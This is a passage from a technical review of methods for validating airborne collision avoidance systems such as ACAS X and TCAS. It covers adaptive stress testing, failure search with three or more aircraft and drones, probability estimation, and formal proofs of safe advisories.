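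Lee and colleagues write that a third aircraft typically made these problems worse, but they do not measure by how much. Replaying an encounter with only the other two aircraft would show whether the third contributed to the NMAC. Without this check, some of the 25 failures may be pairwise failures that happened with another aircraft nearby.

High turn rates caused failures with two aircraft but not with three. In one example with two aircraft, one turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate, which shortened the time to closest approach and left no time for a reversal. The researchers attribute the lack of such failures with three aircraft to the Star model, which points every aircraft towards the centre. The result is therefore not evidence that turns are safer when three aircraft converge.

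### What the likelihood figures mean

The plotted deadlock has a likelihood of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, and the encounter with threats above and below has a likelihood of 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶. These are probability densities for the pilots' commands under the encounter model, so the first figure does not mean that 58 in every 100 million flights end in a deadlock.

The size of a single density figure has no direct meaning, because a density depends on the units of measurement. For example, a density of 0.001 per foot per minute is the same as 0.06 per foot per second. Changing the units of ten vertical-speed commands in this way would multiply the total density by 60¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, without changing the encounter.

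Comparing two densities is more useful if they use the same units and cover a similar number of commands. The two plotted encounters both involve three aircraft and differ in length by only one second. The deadlock's density is almost six billion times that of the other encounter, which suggests that it requires much less unusual flying. Comparisons with two-aircraft encounters are less reliable because those have fewer commands.

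An encounter can also have a high density but be rare in practice. In one two-aircraft failure, an aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second (4,800 feet per minute). Lee and colleagues describe such manoeuvres as operationally very rare, yet the failure has a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, more than 400 times the deadlock's.

To estimate the risk per flight, analysts would need to know how often three equipped aircraft reach starting positions that can lead to a deadlock. They would also need to add up the probabilities of all the paths from each position to a deadlock, because AST returns only one path.

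### A known fault

The researchers learned from the ACAS X developers that the deadlock was already a known issue with coordinating several aircraft in pairs. AST found an example of it without any information about the coordination rules, and developers can replay that encounter when they test a fix.

Pairwise testing could not have found this deadlock by search or random sampling, because two aircraft cannot form a cycle. The earlier random simulation of TCAS with two intruders could not have found it either, because Billingsley and colleagues gave TCAS to only one aircraft. Their simulator could handle up to ten aircraft, but only two could have TCAS without further development.

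Random sampling with three equipped aircraft could, in principle, have found the deadlock. Such a test of an earlier ACAS X prototype produced about 44 induced NMACs per million encounters, or about 130 in the 3 million simulations. Some of these may have been deadlocks, but the published results do not sort them by cause. The evidence that testing with a third equipped aircraft helped reveal the deadlock is therefore stronger than the evidence that search did, although AST may have found examples faster.

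The results also provide little evidence about utility fusion. Lee and colleagues traced the deadlock to coordination and attributed none of the reported failures to the way ACAS X combines costs. They could not inspect those costs in the compiled prototype. Fusion may still have made the deadlock harder to escape. The 2013 prototype's formula for the level-off relies on equipped intruders to move apart. They do not move apart in a deadlock, so a level-off could appear safer than it is.

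### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues looked for faults specific to ACAS X by searching for encounters in which it fails and TCAS succeeds. They ran ACAS Xa and TCAS in parallel simulators on the same random seeds, so the pilots made the same choices until the advisories caused the encounters to diverge.

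The search maximises

g(test) − g(baseline) + Σ (log p(test) + log p(baseline)),

where g is a fixed bonus if an NMAC occurs and minus the miss distance if it does not, and p is the likelihood of the commands at each step. The best paths thus have an NMAC with the system under test, a wide miss with the baseline system, and likely commands in both simulators.

The size of the bonus matters more here than in an ordinary search. Suppose ACAS X misses by 300 feet on one path and TCAS misses by 5,000 feet, for a score of 4,700 before likelihoods are included. On another path, ACAS X has an NMAC and TCAS misses by 1,000 feet, so the score is the bonus plus 1,000. If the bonus is below 3,700, the path without an NMAC ranks higher. The researchers do not give the bonus's value, but they kept the ten best paths from each search instead of one, which helped recover more NMACs.

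The researchers also added a strong penalty for pilots who accelerated hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X developers already knew about those failures and wanted to see others. A similar penalty for deadlocks could have shown what else was likely to go wrong with three aircraft.

Lee and colleagues later reversed the comparison to look for encounters in which TCAS failed and ACAS X succeeded. Both comparisons used only two aircraft.

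| System under test | Baseline | Encounters searched | Paths kept | Paths with an NMAC | Encounters with an NMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa 0.10.3 | TCAS 7.1 | 2,700 | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa 0.10.3 | 2,700 | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

The search found 39 percent more NMAC paths with TCAS under test than with ACAS X. TCAS also failed in more than twice as many encounters, which is a better measure because one encounter can contribute up to ten similar paths. The researchers note that random simulations also favour ACAS X. The counts are small and the search does not sample encounters in realistic proportion, so they do not measure the difference in risk. Each search with ACAS X under test took three hours on one processor, or 8,100 processor-hours for all 2,700 searches.

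Some ACAS X failures came from its later alerts, which are meant to reduce unnecessary warnings. In one example, two aircraft approach each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X tells both to level off, but they cross in altitude first. It then strengthens an advisory in the original direction, which brings them back together. TCAS issues no advisory in the same encounter, and the aircraft avoid an NMAC.

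TCAS had more trouble with repeated reversals. In one case, two aircraft approach almost head-on at the same altitude and cross vertically just as TCAS issues its first advisories. Following them brings the aircraft closer, so TCAS reverses both. Because of the response delays, the aircraft cross twice more before they have an NMAC. ACAS X avoids this by issuing its advisories slightly earlier and keeping them in force.

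Comparing ACAS X and TCAS with three aircraft would reveal more about multi-threat logic. The two systems use the same coordination messages, so the search would tend to miss deadlocks that affect both. The failures it did find could still come from differences in how each system handles a single intruder. Researchers could isolate the effect of fusion by comparing two builds of ACAS X that differ only in how they combine costs. The existing search algorithm would work for this, because it treats each simulator as a black box.

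### Sorting failures automatically

The researchers sorted the two-aircraft failures in the original study by hand, which becomes impractical with hundreds of them. In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) developed a program to do this for a larger set of 10,000 encounters from stress tests of ACAS X prototype 0.9.8. The set included 863 NMACs, all between two aircraft.

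The program builds a decision tree, which divides encounters into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions. These questions can be about whether something happens at any point or holds throughout, such as whether an advisory is ever active while the pilot is responding. In an ordinary tree, each question is about one value at one moment, such as an aircraft's vertical speed at 20 seconds, which works poorly when similar events happen at different times.

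The program finds useful questions by combining and mutating logical expressions, favouring short ones that separate NMACs from safe encounters. Each encounter has 77 quantities recorded every second for 50 seconds, including the aircraft's motion, the pilots' commands and the system's advisories. One of the resulting trees sorted the encounters into 16 groups using at most four questions for each encounter, and six of those groups contained NMACs.

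One group contained only two encounters, in which one aircraft accelerated sharply towards the other just before they met. In another group, the aircraft crossed in altitude without an advisory and then turned back towards each other. In a further group, the aircraft crossed during the pilot's response delay, a pattern the researchers had also found by hand in the first study.

The program correctly classified 95.9 percent of encounters outside its training data as NMACs or safe encounters. Labelling every encounter safe would have been correct 91.4 percent of the time, so a fairer measure is the average of two shares: the NMACs classified correctly and the safe encounters classified correctly. The program scored 90.5 percent on this measure, compared with 80.8 percent for an ordinary decision tree.

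The same method could describe the three-way deadlock with one short question, which is whether all three aircraft ever have a multi-threat advisory at the same time. Learning that question from examples would probably require many more failures than the 25 found in the original three-aircraft searches. It would also require safe encounters for comparison, including those in which only the middle aircraft levels off.

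## Failure search applied to drones and dense traffic

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing (AST) on ACAS Xa, which gives vertical advisories to large aircraft. ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, can also command turns, and many drones can stop or change speed abruptly. A NASA team later applied AST to sXu. Researchers at George Washington University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory extended it to traffic with 30 aircraft, though they simulated airliners instead of drones.

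### NASA's search of ACAS sXu

In January 2022, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues presented *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, which searched an sXu prototype for the most likely small near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. They argue that random sampling often finds such rare events only if testers aim it at situations they already suspect. That makes it a poor fit for independent verification, which is meant to find unforeseen problems.

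Lipkis and Agogino (2023) describe the set-up of NASA's sXu tests in slides for *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*. The search controls turn rate, vertical rate and forward acceleration. Each drone is a simple multirotor that can accelerate at up to half the acceleration due to gravity (g). It starts to follow an advisory after one second, either turning at 3 degrees per second or accelerating vertically at a quarter to a third of g.

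These settings give a badly flown drone an advantage over one trying to avoid it. If the half-g limit also applies vertically, a drone in level flight can move 15 feet up or down in about 1.4 seconds. A drone following an advisory needs 1.7 to 1.9 seconds to move the same distance, plus the one-second delay. A sudden climb or descent just before two drones pass can therefore cause a failure that no advisory could prevent.

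According to the slides, the trained search had a "failure elicitation rate" of 97 percent, presumably the share of runs that ended in a small near mid-air collision. The search therefore works well, and failures are possible from nearly all the starting positions it used. The rate does not measure how unusual the flying had to be, so it is of little use for estimating the risk in service.

Lipkis, Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into categories, and the slides plot one example, a "freeze failure" in which two drones approach each other at almost the same altitude. The plot's labels appear to mean "do not climb" for one drone and "do not descend" for the other. Both advisories allow level flight, so neither drone has to leave the altitude they share. This would resemble the three-aircraft deadlock in ACAS Xa, but with only two aircraft. However, the caption gives a closest distance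 of 183 feet horizontally and about 2 feet vertically, which is outside the 50-foot limit for a failure. The slides do not explain the discrepancy.

The definition of failure and the plotted encounter both involve two aircraft, and neither the slides nor the abstract of the 2022 paper mentions a third, so NASA's tests appear to have been pairwise. Such tests could reveal faults in the advisories against one intruder and in the coordination of two drones, but not in utility fusion, multi-threat level-offs or coordination among three drones. They also could not show what sXu does when a turn would avoid one intruder but bring the drone closer to another.

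### Learning from many starting positions

Each path that Lee and colleagues' tree search finds is useful only from the starting position used in that search. The NASA team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network. The network takes the simulator's current state, such as the aircraft's positions and speeds, and outputs the next disturbance, so what it learns in one encounter can help in similar ones. Lipkis, Lee and colleagues found that PPO significantly outperformed the tree search. PPO needs access to the simulator's state, but the collision avoidance system itself can remain a black box.

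The 2023 paper by Lipkis and Agogino also describes a reward that guides the search at every step, instead of only at the end:

log p(x | s) + k × [d(s) − d(s′)] + a bonus for a failure.

Here p(x | s) is the likelihood of disturbance x in situation s, d is the distance to failure, s′ is the next situation and k is a constant. Over a whole encounter, the middle terms add up to k times the initial distance minus k times the final distance. Since the distance at a failure is zero, these terms add the same amount to the score of every failure that starts from the same position, and the search still ranks the most likely one highest.

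For several aircraft, Lipkis and Agogino suggest measuring the distance between the closest two, which tends to favour pairwise failures. They add that a trained policy finds only the most likely failure from each starting position. If three drones could reach either a simple pairwise failure or a slightly less likely deadlock, the search would find only the pairwise failure. Each additional aircraft adds pairs whose failures could keep the search from finding a multi-threat failure. To counter this, testers could penalise failures they already know, as Lee and colleagues did when they compared ACAS Xa with TCAS.

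### More aircraft, more disturbances

Each aircraft also adds its own disturbances. In an 18-second encounter with three commands per drone per second, the search covers 108 values for two drones, 162 for three and 540 for ten. If each command had only three possible values, adding the third drone would multiply the number of possible sequences by 3⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁵.

A neural network can search for failures without trying every possible maneuver, but controlling several intruders also makes failures easier to force. A drone can usually avoid one badly flown intruder if it has enough warning. If several close in from different directions, the drone may have no escape route, and testers then learn nothing from a collision about the quality of the avoidance logic. Lipkis and Agogino write that testers must limit an opponent's power to disrupt to get realistic failures, and that testers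 often set this limit with a hand-picked rule.

AST uses likelihood instead. If the pilots of n aircraft act independently, the search looks for the failure with the highest value of

Σₜ Σᵢ log p(xᵢₜ | sₜ),

where xᵢₜ is what the pilot of aircraft i does at second t. Suppose a certain reckless manoeuvre is a hundredth as likely as normal flying. A failure that needs one pilot to do this keeps a hundredth of the likelihood of normal flying, one that needs two pilots keeps a ten-thousandth, and one that needs three keeps a millionth. The search therefore prefers failures that need fewer reckless pilots.

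However, this ranks failures without ruling any out. If the system can handle all plausible disturbances, the search will still return an implausible failure, provided the bonus for failing is large enough. Testers then have to judge whether aircraft would really fly that way.

The search also ranks each path separately, which becomes misleading in dense traffic. Suppose each pilot has a 1 percent chance of flying recklessly in a given period. With three aircraft, the chance that at least two pilots do so is about 0.03 percent. With 30 aircraft, it is about 3.6 percent, because there are 435 pairs instead of 3. But a path with two reckless pilots carries the same penalty in both cases, so the search ranks such failures no higher with 30 aircraft than with three.

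Assuming independence causes a different problem when aircraft share a source of error. If a satellite navigation outage affects ten drones at once in one of every 1,000 flights, a model that treats the outages as independent gives the event a probability of 10⁻³⁰ instead of 10⁻³. The search would then avoid an important real-world failure. Testers can prevent this by modelling the outage as a single disturbance that affects all the drones.

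Another approach treats danger and likelihood as separate objectives. In *Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution Using Agent-Based Simulation and Multi-Objective Search*, Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2016) searched for encounters that expose faults and are also likely to happen. A search with two objectives can give the tester a range of compromises to choose from, from ordinary encounters that are slightly dangerous to strange ones that are very dangerous. They built each multi-drone encounter from several pairwise ones, so the number of values to search grows in proportion to the number of intruders.

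### A search with several disruptive aircraft

Guo, Brittain and Wei introduced Multi-Agent Hybrid Adaptive Stress Testing (MAHAST) in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, presented at the 2023 Digital Avionics Systems Conference. They argue that earlier searches tested only one aircraft carrying the system and varied either other aircraft's behaviour or the simulation settings, never both. In dense traffic, many aircraft carry the system and affect one another, and a disturbance may cause a failure only under certain settings. Their point about combined causes is fair, but Lee and colleagues had already tested encounters where all three aircraft carried ACAS X.

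MAHAST tests a learned system that Brittain and Wei published in 2019, so two of the three researchers were testing their own design. The system only tells aircraft to speed up, slow down or keep their speed, with a new instruction every 12 seconds. Katz and colleagues report that speed changes have limited benefit in last-moment collision avoidance but may be more useful for keeping aircraft apart earlier. The system works at that earlier stage, and a failure here is a conflict, meaning that two aircraft come within 3 nautical miles of each other. That distance is about 36 times the horizontal limit for an NMAC.

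In each simulation, 30 Airbus A320s fly along two crossing routes and cannot leave them. The aircraft enter four to six minutes apart, although Guo and colleagues describe the traffic as high-density. Even at the minimum speed of 156 knots, an aircraft covers about 10 nautical miles in four minutes. The 30 aircraft therefore pass through one after another, and the results provide little evidence about three or more converging at once.

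The search controls one, two or five of the 30 aircraft and tries to make them cause conflicts, while the others carry the system under test. Every disruptive aircraft uses a copy of the same neural network, which takes as input that aircraft's own state and those of its five nearest neighbours. Each copy chooses among three options at every step, whereas a single controller for five aircraft would have to choose among 243 combinations. The network learns from the experience of all the disruptive aircraft, and their places in the traffic change at random between training runs so that it cannot memorise one arrangement.

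MAHAST's reward is 1 when a disruptive aircraft gets within 3 nautical miles of another aircraft, less than 1 when the distance is between 3 and 10 nautical miles, and 0 beyond that. The reward has no likelihood term, so MAHAST keeps the disturbances realistic only by limiting the number of disruptive aircraft, their speeds and their routes.

### How much the search added

Guo and colleagues compared the trained network with disruptive aircraft that choose their speed changes at random. The table shows the average number of aircraft involved in conflicts per simulation over 200 simulations. The last two columns count only conflicts between two aircraft that both carry the system.

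| Disruptive aircraft | All conflicts, trained | All conflicts, random | Both carry the system, trained | Both carry the system, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Training increased the number of aircraft in conflicts by 68 percent with one disruptive aircraft and 83 percent with two, but by only 2 percent with five. A disruptive aircraft leaves the simulation after its first conflict, so its success rate can be estimated. If every conflict involves two aircraft, trained aircraft caused a conflict about 92 percent of the time with one disruptive aircraft, 90 percent with two and 53 percent with five. Random aircraft did so about half the time in all three cases.

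The low figure with five aircraft is probably due to training that went badly, rather than to the search failing as the number of aircraft grows. In another test, Guo and colleagues added aircraft that have lost communication, cannot detect others and keep a constant speed. With five disruptive aircraft and one of these silent aircraft, the trained network succeeded about 85 percent of the time. One silent aircraft in 30 could hardly make such a difference. The paper does not report how much results vary between training runs.

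The trained network caused more conflicts than random choices in 11 of the 12 tests with silent aircraft, but many of the conflicts did not depend on the search. With one disruptive aircraft and ten silent ones, an average of 8.09 aircraft were in conflicts, including 5.48 in conflicts between a silent aircraft and one carrying the system. With random speed changes, an average of 5.38 aircraft were in conflicts of that kind. Ordinary simulation would therefore have revealed the system's difficulty with aircraft that hold their speed.

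Conflicts between two aircraft that both carry the system matter most here, because a third, disruptive aircraft may have caused them, and pairwise testing could not find such cases. Training increased these conflicts in 9 of the 12 tests with silent aircraft. Guo and colleagues suggest that the disruptive aircraft learned to cooperate and push others into conflict. The reward does not directly encourage this, because it depends only on each disruptive aircraft's own distance to its nearest neighbour. The paper gives no conflict rate for the same traffic without disruptive aircraft, so it is unclear how many of these conflicts would have happened anyway.

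### Forced conflicts and narrow speed limits

MAHAST's limits do not prevent forced conflicts. Suppose an aircraft carrying the system flies between two disruptive ones on the same route, 20 nautical miles from each, or about five minutes' flying at 240 knots. If the one in front slows to 156 knots and the one behind accelerates to the maximum of 346 knots, the 40-mile gap between them shrinks at 190 knots and falls below 6 miles after about 11 minutes. The middle aircraft is then within 3 miles of at least one of them, whatever speed it has flown. A single disruptive aircraft could not force a conflict this way on an otherwise empty route, because the aircraft carrying the system could match its speed.

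The paper does not separate forced conflicts from avoidable ones. Testers could do so by replaying each conflict and checking whether any permitted sequence of speed changes would have prevented it. This would distinguish the two more clearly than limiting the number of disruptive aircraft, since two are sometimes enough to force a conflict and even five may not always be.

MAHAST also searches for settings that cause conflicts when every aircraft carries the system. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which estimates the number of failures for untested settings from those already tried. The next setting to test is the one with the highest value of

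μ(x) + kσ(x),

where μ(x) is the estimated number of failures for setting x, σ(x) is the uncertainty of that estimate, and k determines how strongly the search favours settings it knows little about.

| What the search varied | Most aircraft in conflicts, search | Most aircraft in conflicts, random |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum speed | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Minimum and maximum speed | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Minimum speed, number of disruptive aircraft and their actions | 7.00 | 4.80 |

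The search did better than random choices each time, although the plot for the combined search shows it getting stuck in several local optima. Guo and colleagues do not report which speeds produced the most conflicts. The minimum speed could rise to 280 knots and the maximum could fall to 300. An aircraft limited to that 20-knot range would need nine minutes to gain or lose 3 nautical miles by changing speed. Many of the conflicts in the second row may therefore come from the system having too little room to adjust speeds, not from poor decisions.

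### Estimating the probability of a failure

Estimating how often a type of failure occurs would clear up some of the confusion over forced and implausible failures. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) combine search with importance sampling to try to estimate this. Their search first finds a path to failure. They then draw many random variations around that path and weight each by p/q, its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one.

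They tested this on a simulated landing in gusty wind, for which they could calculate the exact failure probability, 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million samples, the estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Random sampling would need more than a trillion simulations on average to produce one failure. But the example had only one aircraft and no avoidance system.

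More aircraft make the method less reliable, because the weight p/q is a product over every disturbance at every second. Suppose the mismatch between the two models increases the number of samples needed by 5 percent for each disturbance. A third drone with 54 disturbances would then multiply that number by 1.05⁵⁴, or about 14, as would each additional drone.

*Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) replaces importance sampling with a Markov chain. The chain starts from a failure the search has found, makes random changes to the disturbances, and keeps only those that still lead to failure, favouring the more likely ones. A related procedure estimates the logarithm of the failure probability. In a test with one drone that drifts up and down at random, the exact probability was 9.9 × 10⁻¹² and the estimate was about 8.6 × 10⁻¹², with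 a standard error equivalent to a factor of about 1.8.

Lipkis and Agogino's other test gives better evidence for search because it contains a software fault. A multirotor has to hover at the centre of a square, but a sign error in its controller creates diagonal corridors in which the controller does nothing. Ten million random simulations produced no failures. PPO had no information about the code, but learned to push the drone along the corridors in about 10,000 runs. Search can therefore find a fault that random sampling misses, but this test again involved only one vehicle. Lipkis and Agogino mention simulating several aircraft with collision avoidance systems as a possible application, but do not test it.

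### Newer learned systems

The learned system in MAHAST dates from 2019, so its conflict rates do not describe current designs. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) simulates different companies' drone fleets over Dallas, with each company training its own policy. The learned policies completed more missions than strong rule-based ones and reached a stable way of sharing the airspace. A learned policy interacted more safely with a rule-based policy than with another learned one. Fleets with stronger configurations also tended to gain an advantage. MAHAST gave every aircraft under test the same system, so it could not have found problems caused by mixing systems.

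*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) examines satellite navigation errors, which can make a drone on a collision course appear safely separated. Earlier researchers trained policies to withstand such errors up to a fixed bound. This paper evaluates protections for learned policies when the errors are chosen to cause harm. A bound limits how far an opponent can falsify a position, but it allows every error within the limit equally, however unlikely. Neither of these 2026 studies tests ACAS X.

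Yang, Egorov and colleagues also searched for failures in the planning layer, applying optimisation to drone traffic management in *Stress Testing of UAS Traffic Management Decision Making Systems* (2020). According to Guo and colleagues, Yang's team then improved safety by changing the settings that led to the most failures.

### The multi-threat logic of ACAS Xu

As of October 2026, no published search appears to have tested how ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, handles several threats at once. The closest work is a doctoral thesis, *Supporting Validation of UAV Sense-and-Avoid Algorithms with Agent-Based Simulation and Evolutionary Search* (Zou, 2016). Zou applied evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the most dangerous encounters found so far, to a prototype of ACAS Xu. The thesis's multi-drone tests, however, cover a different algorithm, ORCA-3D, in which each drone does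 its share of the avoiding and expects the others to do theirs. The Xu prototype also predates the 2020 standard.

A search of Xu with two or more intruders could look for faults specific to its horizontal logic. For example, it could give a reward whenever messages from two other aircraft forbid an aircraft from turning left or right, even if no NMAC follows. The search would then be less likely to return another pairwise failure. Comparing it with a random search given the same computing time would show whether the guided search was necessary.

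## What mathematical proof and exhaustive checking can show

Random sampling and guided search simulate only some of the possible encounters, so they cannot rule out a failure. Formal verification covers every case within a mathematical model. In theorem proving, researchers prove from the model's equations that no near mid-air collision (NMAC) can occur, and software checks each step of the proof. In model checking, a program checks every state the model can reach.

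As Lee and colleagues point out, mathematical proof and exhaustive checking both scale poorly, so researchers tend to simplify the model or verify only part of the system. For ACAS X, the main simplification has been to assume a single intruder. If an automated prover finds no proof, the claim may still be true.

### Where each advisory is safe

The ACAS X table is too large to reason about directly, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out where each advisory is safe and then compared the results with the table. Their model has two aircraft. The intruder flies in a straight line at a constant vertical speed. The ownship also keeps its course, and its pilot always follows the advisory with at least a set vertical acceleration.

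For a climb advisory, the proof follows the least that a complying pilot may do. If the ownship starts with vertical speed v, accelerates at a, and has to reach vertical speed u, its height gain after t seconds is

- vt + at²/2 until it reaches u
- ut − (u − v)²/(2a) after that.

Any pilot who climbs harder will be above this path, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is more than 100 feet below the path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally.

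For example, suppose a level aircraft accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity (g) until it is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). After the first three seconds or so, it has climbed 25t − 39 feet, where t is the time in seconds since the climb began. It needs about 5.6 seconds to get 100 feet above an intruder at its original altitude. If the two aircraft close at 800 feet per second, the climb is safe as long as the intruder is more than about 4,900 feet away. If the intruder is 300 feet higher, it must be more than about 14,500 feet away.

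This example and the first theorem assume that the pilot reacts at once. Under that theorem, no NMAC ever occurs if the aircraft start in the safe region and every new advisory passes this test. Later theorems add a reaction delay and allow advisories that are safe only because the system can strengthen or reverse them in time.

Jeannin and colleagues' model describes each advisory by one direction and one target vertical speed. They left out the multi-threat level-off, which limits both climb and descent, because the model cannot represent it.

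*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that these proofs took hundreds of hours of human work and presents a way to generate formulas for the safe region automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the first theorem to show that an easier-to-compute version of the region is also safe. Both papers still consider only two aircraft.

### Testing the table against the theorems

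Jeannin and colleagues then checked the advice for all 648 billion situations stored in one version of the ACAS X tables, which took about eight days on ten 48-core computers. They counted a situation as a counterexample if its advisory failed the safety test but another advisory would have passed.

Jeannin and colleagues found conflicts between the tables and the theorems. Not every counterexample is dangerous, because the test is stricter than necessary in some situations. A table without counterexamples would not prove that ACAS X is safe, because the system interpolates between the stored situations and its sensors are imperfect. They therefore call this comparison a thorough test rather than a verification.

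With two intruders, the same check would take about 17 million years on the same computers, because the second intruder's position and motion would multiply the number of situations on the same grid by about 786 million. The check would also have to include utility fusion.

### An intruder that chooses its own manoeuvres

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) drop the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They model the encounter as a game between two independent players. The ownship tries to avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and the intruder may make any maneuver within set limits, including the worst possible one. They prove seven theorems of increasing complexity, all for two aircraft.

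In the models with vertical manoeuvres, the intruder can accelerate up or down at any rate up to c, and its acceleration can change any number of times. The ownship does not know the intruder's acceleration. If an advisory normally requires an acceleration of a, the ownship can allow for the worst case by accelerating at a + c. It then gains vertical speed relative to the intruder at a rate of at least a, whatever the intruder does, so the safe region for a straight-flying intruder still applies.

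This strategy can require more acceleration than pilots normally use. ACAS X assumes that pilots accelerate at g/4 for a first advisory and g/3 for a strengthened one. If the intruder can accelerate at g/8, the ownship needs 3g/8, which is more than either. The guarantee is also weaker in one respect, because the game theorems show only that a suitable response exists, while Jeannin and colleagues' theorems cover every pilot who complies with the advisory.

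The theorems apply only if the intruder is less manoeuvrable than the ownship. One theorem also covers an intruder that changes the horizontal closing speed within limits, but only when each advisory must be safe without later correction.

Allowing advisories that rely on a later correction makes the proofs much longer. For an intruder that flies straight, the proof grows from 163 steps, which take 18 seconds to check, to 3,402 steps, which take 30 minutes. Letting the intruder manoeuvre vertically adds only 33 steps to the 163-step proof. With later corrections allowed, the proof for a manoeuvring intruder has 2,782 steps and takes 23 minutes to check. It is shorter than the proof for a straight-flying intruder because experience with the earlier proof helped the researchers find a better structure. They still had to simplify much of the arithmetic by hand. Each further intruder would add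 its own variables and decisions.

### Model checking and neural networks

Cleaveland and colleagues also review work by Von Essen and Giannakopoulou, who used a different method, probabilistic model checking, to analyze a decision process similar to the one behind the ACAS X table. This method calculates the probability of various unwanted events across every path through the model. The model divides continuous motion into discrete steps and assumes that the intruder moves at random. The calculated probabilities are exact for that model, but they are only as realistic as these assumptions.

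In an earlier analysis of TCAS, Lygeros and Lynch assume that two equipped aircraft always end up with opposite advisories. Cleaveland and colleagues criticise this assumption even for two aircraft. If three aircraft each climb or descend, at least two must go the same way, so the assumption cannot hold for every pair.

Researchers have also trained neural networks to approximate the ACAS X tables, including the horizontal table of ACAS Xu, because the networks take up less memory. Katz and colleagues write that these networks were among the first applications of neural network verification. For example, a tool can check that a network always advises an upward sense when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. Cleaveland and colleagues object that such tools cannot represent continuous motion. The tools can therefore verify individual decisions, but not whether the aircraft will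 miss each other.

A network that replaces a one-intruder table covers only one intruder, and so does any property proved about it. To verify a decision with two intruders, a tool would have to analyse two copies of the network together with the rule that combines their outputs. The horizontal table has seven inputs, and the two copies would have twelve in total because they share the ownship's speed and current advisory. This analysis is far more manageable than listing every situation, but the verification work that Katz and colleagues describe does not include it.

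### Why safety against each intruder is not enough

Proofs for two aircraft do not automatically extend to three. Suppose the ownship is level at 10,000 feet, and two level intruders will both pass it in six seconds, one at 10,060 feet and the other at 9,940 feet. The ownship must be at least 100 feet above or below each intruder when they pass. It can immediately climb or descend at up to 25 feet per second, so it can reach any altitude between 9,850 and 10,150 feet. That is enough to avoid either intruder alone, but no altitude in that range is at least 100 feet from both.

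| Intruders present | Safe altitudes within reach |
|---|---|
| Only the one at 10,060 feet | 9,850 to 9,960 feet |
| Only the one at 9,940 feet | 10,040 to 10,150 feet |
| Both | None |

The ownship can escape either intruder alone, and the intruders are 120 feet apart, so all three pairs are safe when considered separately. But no manoeuvre that works against one intruder also works against the other. A pairwise proof shows that a safe manoeuvre exists for each intruder, but an encounter with several intruders requires one manoeuvre that is safe for all of them.

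Proving that every group of three aircraft is safe would not prove that every group of four is. With ten seconds left, the ownship can reach any altitude from 9,750 to 10,250 feet, a range of 500 feet. Each intruder blocks at most 200 feet of this range, so two intruders can never block all of it, but three can if they are at 9,830, 10,000 and 10,170 feet.

Level intruders numbering n can block up to 200n feet of altitude, and in t seconds the ownship can reach altitudes spanning 50t feet. It therefore needs 4n seconds to be sure of escaping, plus time for the pilot to react and the aircraft to build up vertical speed. Turning may also help it escape, but can bring it closer to another aircraft.

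Jeannin and colleagues' results carry over to several intruders only when the same advisory is safe against each one without any later correction. Their theorems cover every flight path that complies with an advisory, so an ownship that follows this one will avoid all the intruders, as long as each flies straight.

Advisories that rely on a later correction are different, because two intruders may require conflicting corrections, such as a stronger climb for one and a reversal for the other. The strategies in the game theorems can conflict in the same way. If the intruders also have collision avoidance systems, the agreements between each pair of aircraft may be incompatible too, as in the three-way coordination deadlock.

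In simulations with three aircraft, testers could take the advisory that ACAS X issues after combining the costs and run the safe-region test on it once for each intruder. An advisory that passes against one intruder but fails against another would deserve a closer look, even if the simulated encounter ended safely. The computation needed for this test grows only in proportion to the number of intruders.

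### Tracing the collisions that TCAS can induce

A few researchers have applied exhaustive methods to three or more aircraft by asking which traffic could turn a successful manoeuvre into a new collision. Tang, Piera and Guasch did this for TCAS in *Coloured Petri Net-based Traffic Collision Avoidance System encounter model*, using a coloured Petri net. A Petri net represents a system as a set of conditions and the events that change them. In a coloured Petri net, each item also carries data, such as an aircraft's position and speed. From a given starting point, a program can build a tree of every state that may follow and the events that lead to it.

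Tang and colleagues start with one flight path and a number of other aircraft, then generate the surrounding traffic that would lead to an induced collision. Most encounter simulations instead start from a complete set of flight paths and check whether the aircraft collide. Tang and colleagues suggest storing the generated traffic patterns in a database so that controllers' software could recognise similar traffic 10 to 20 minutes ahead.

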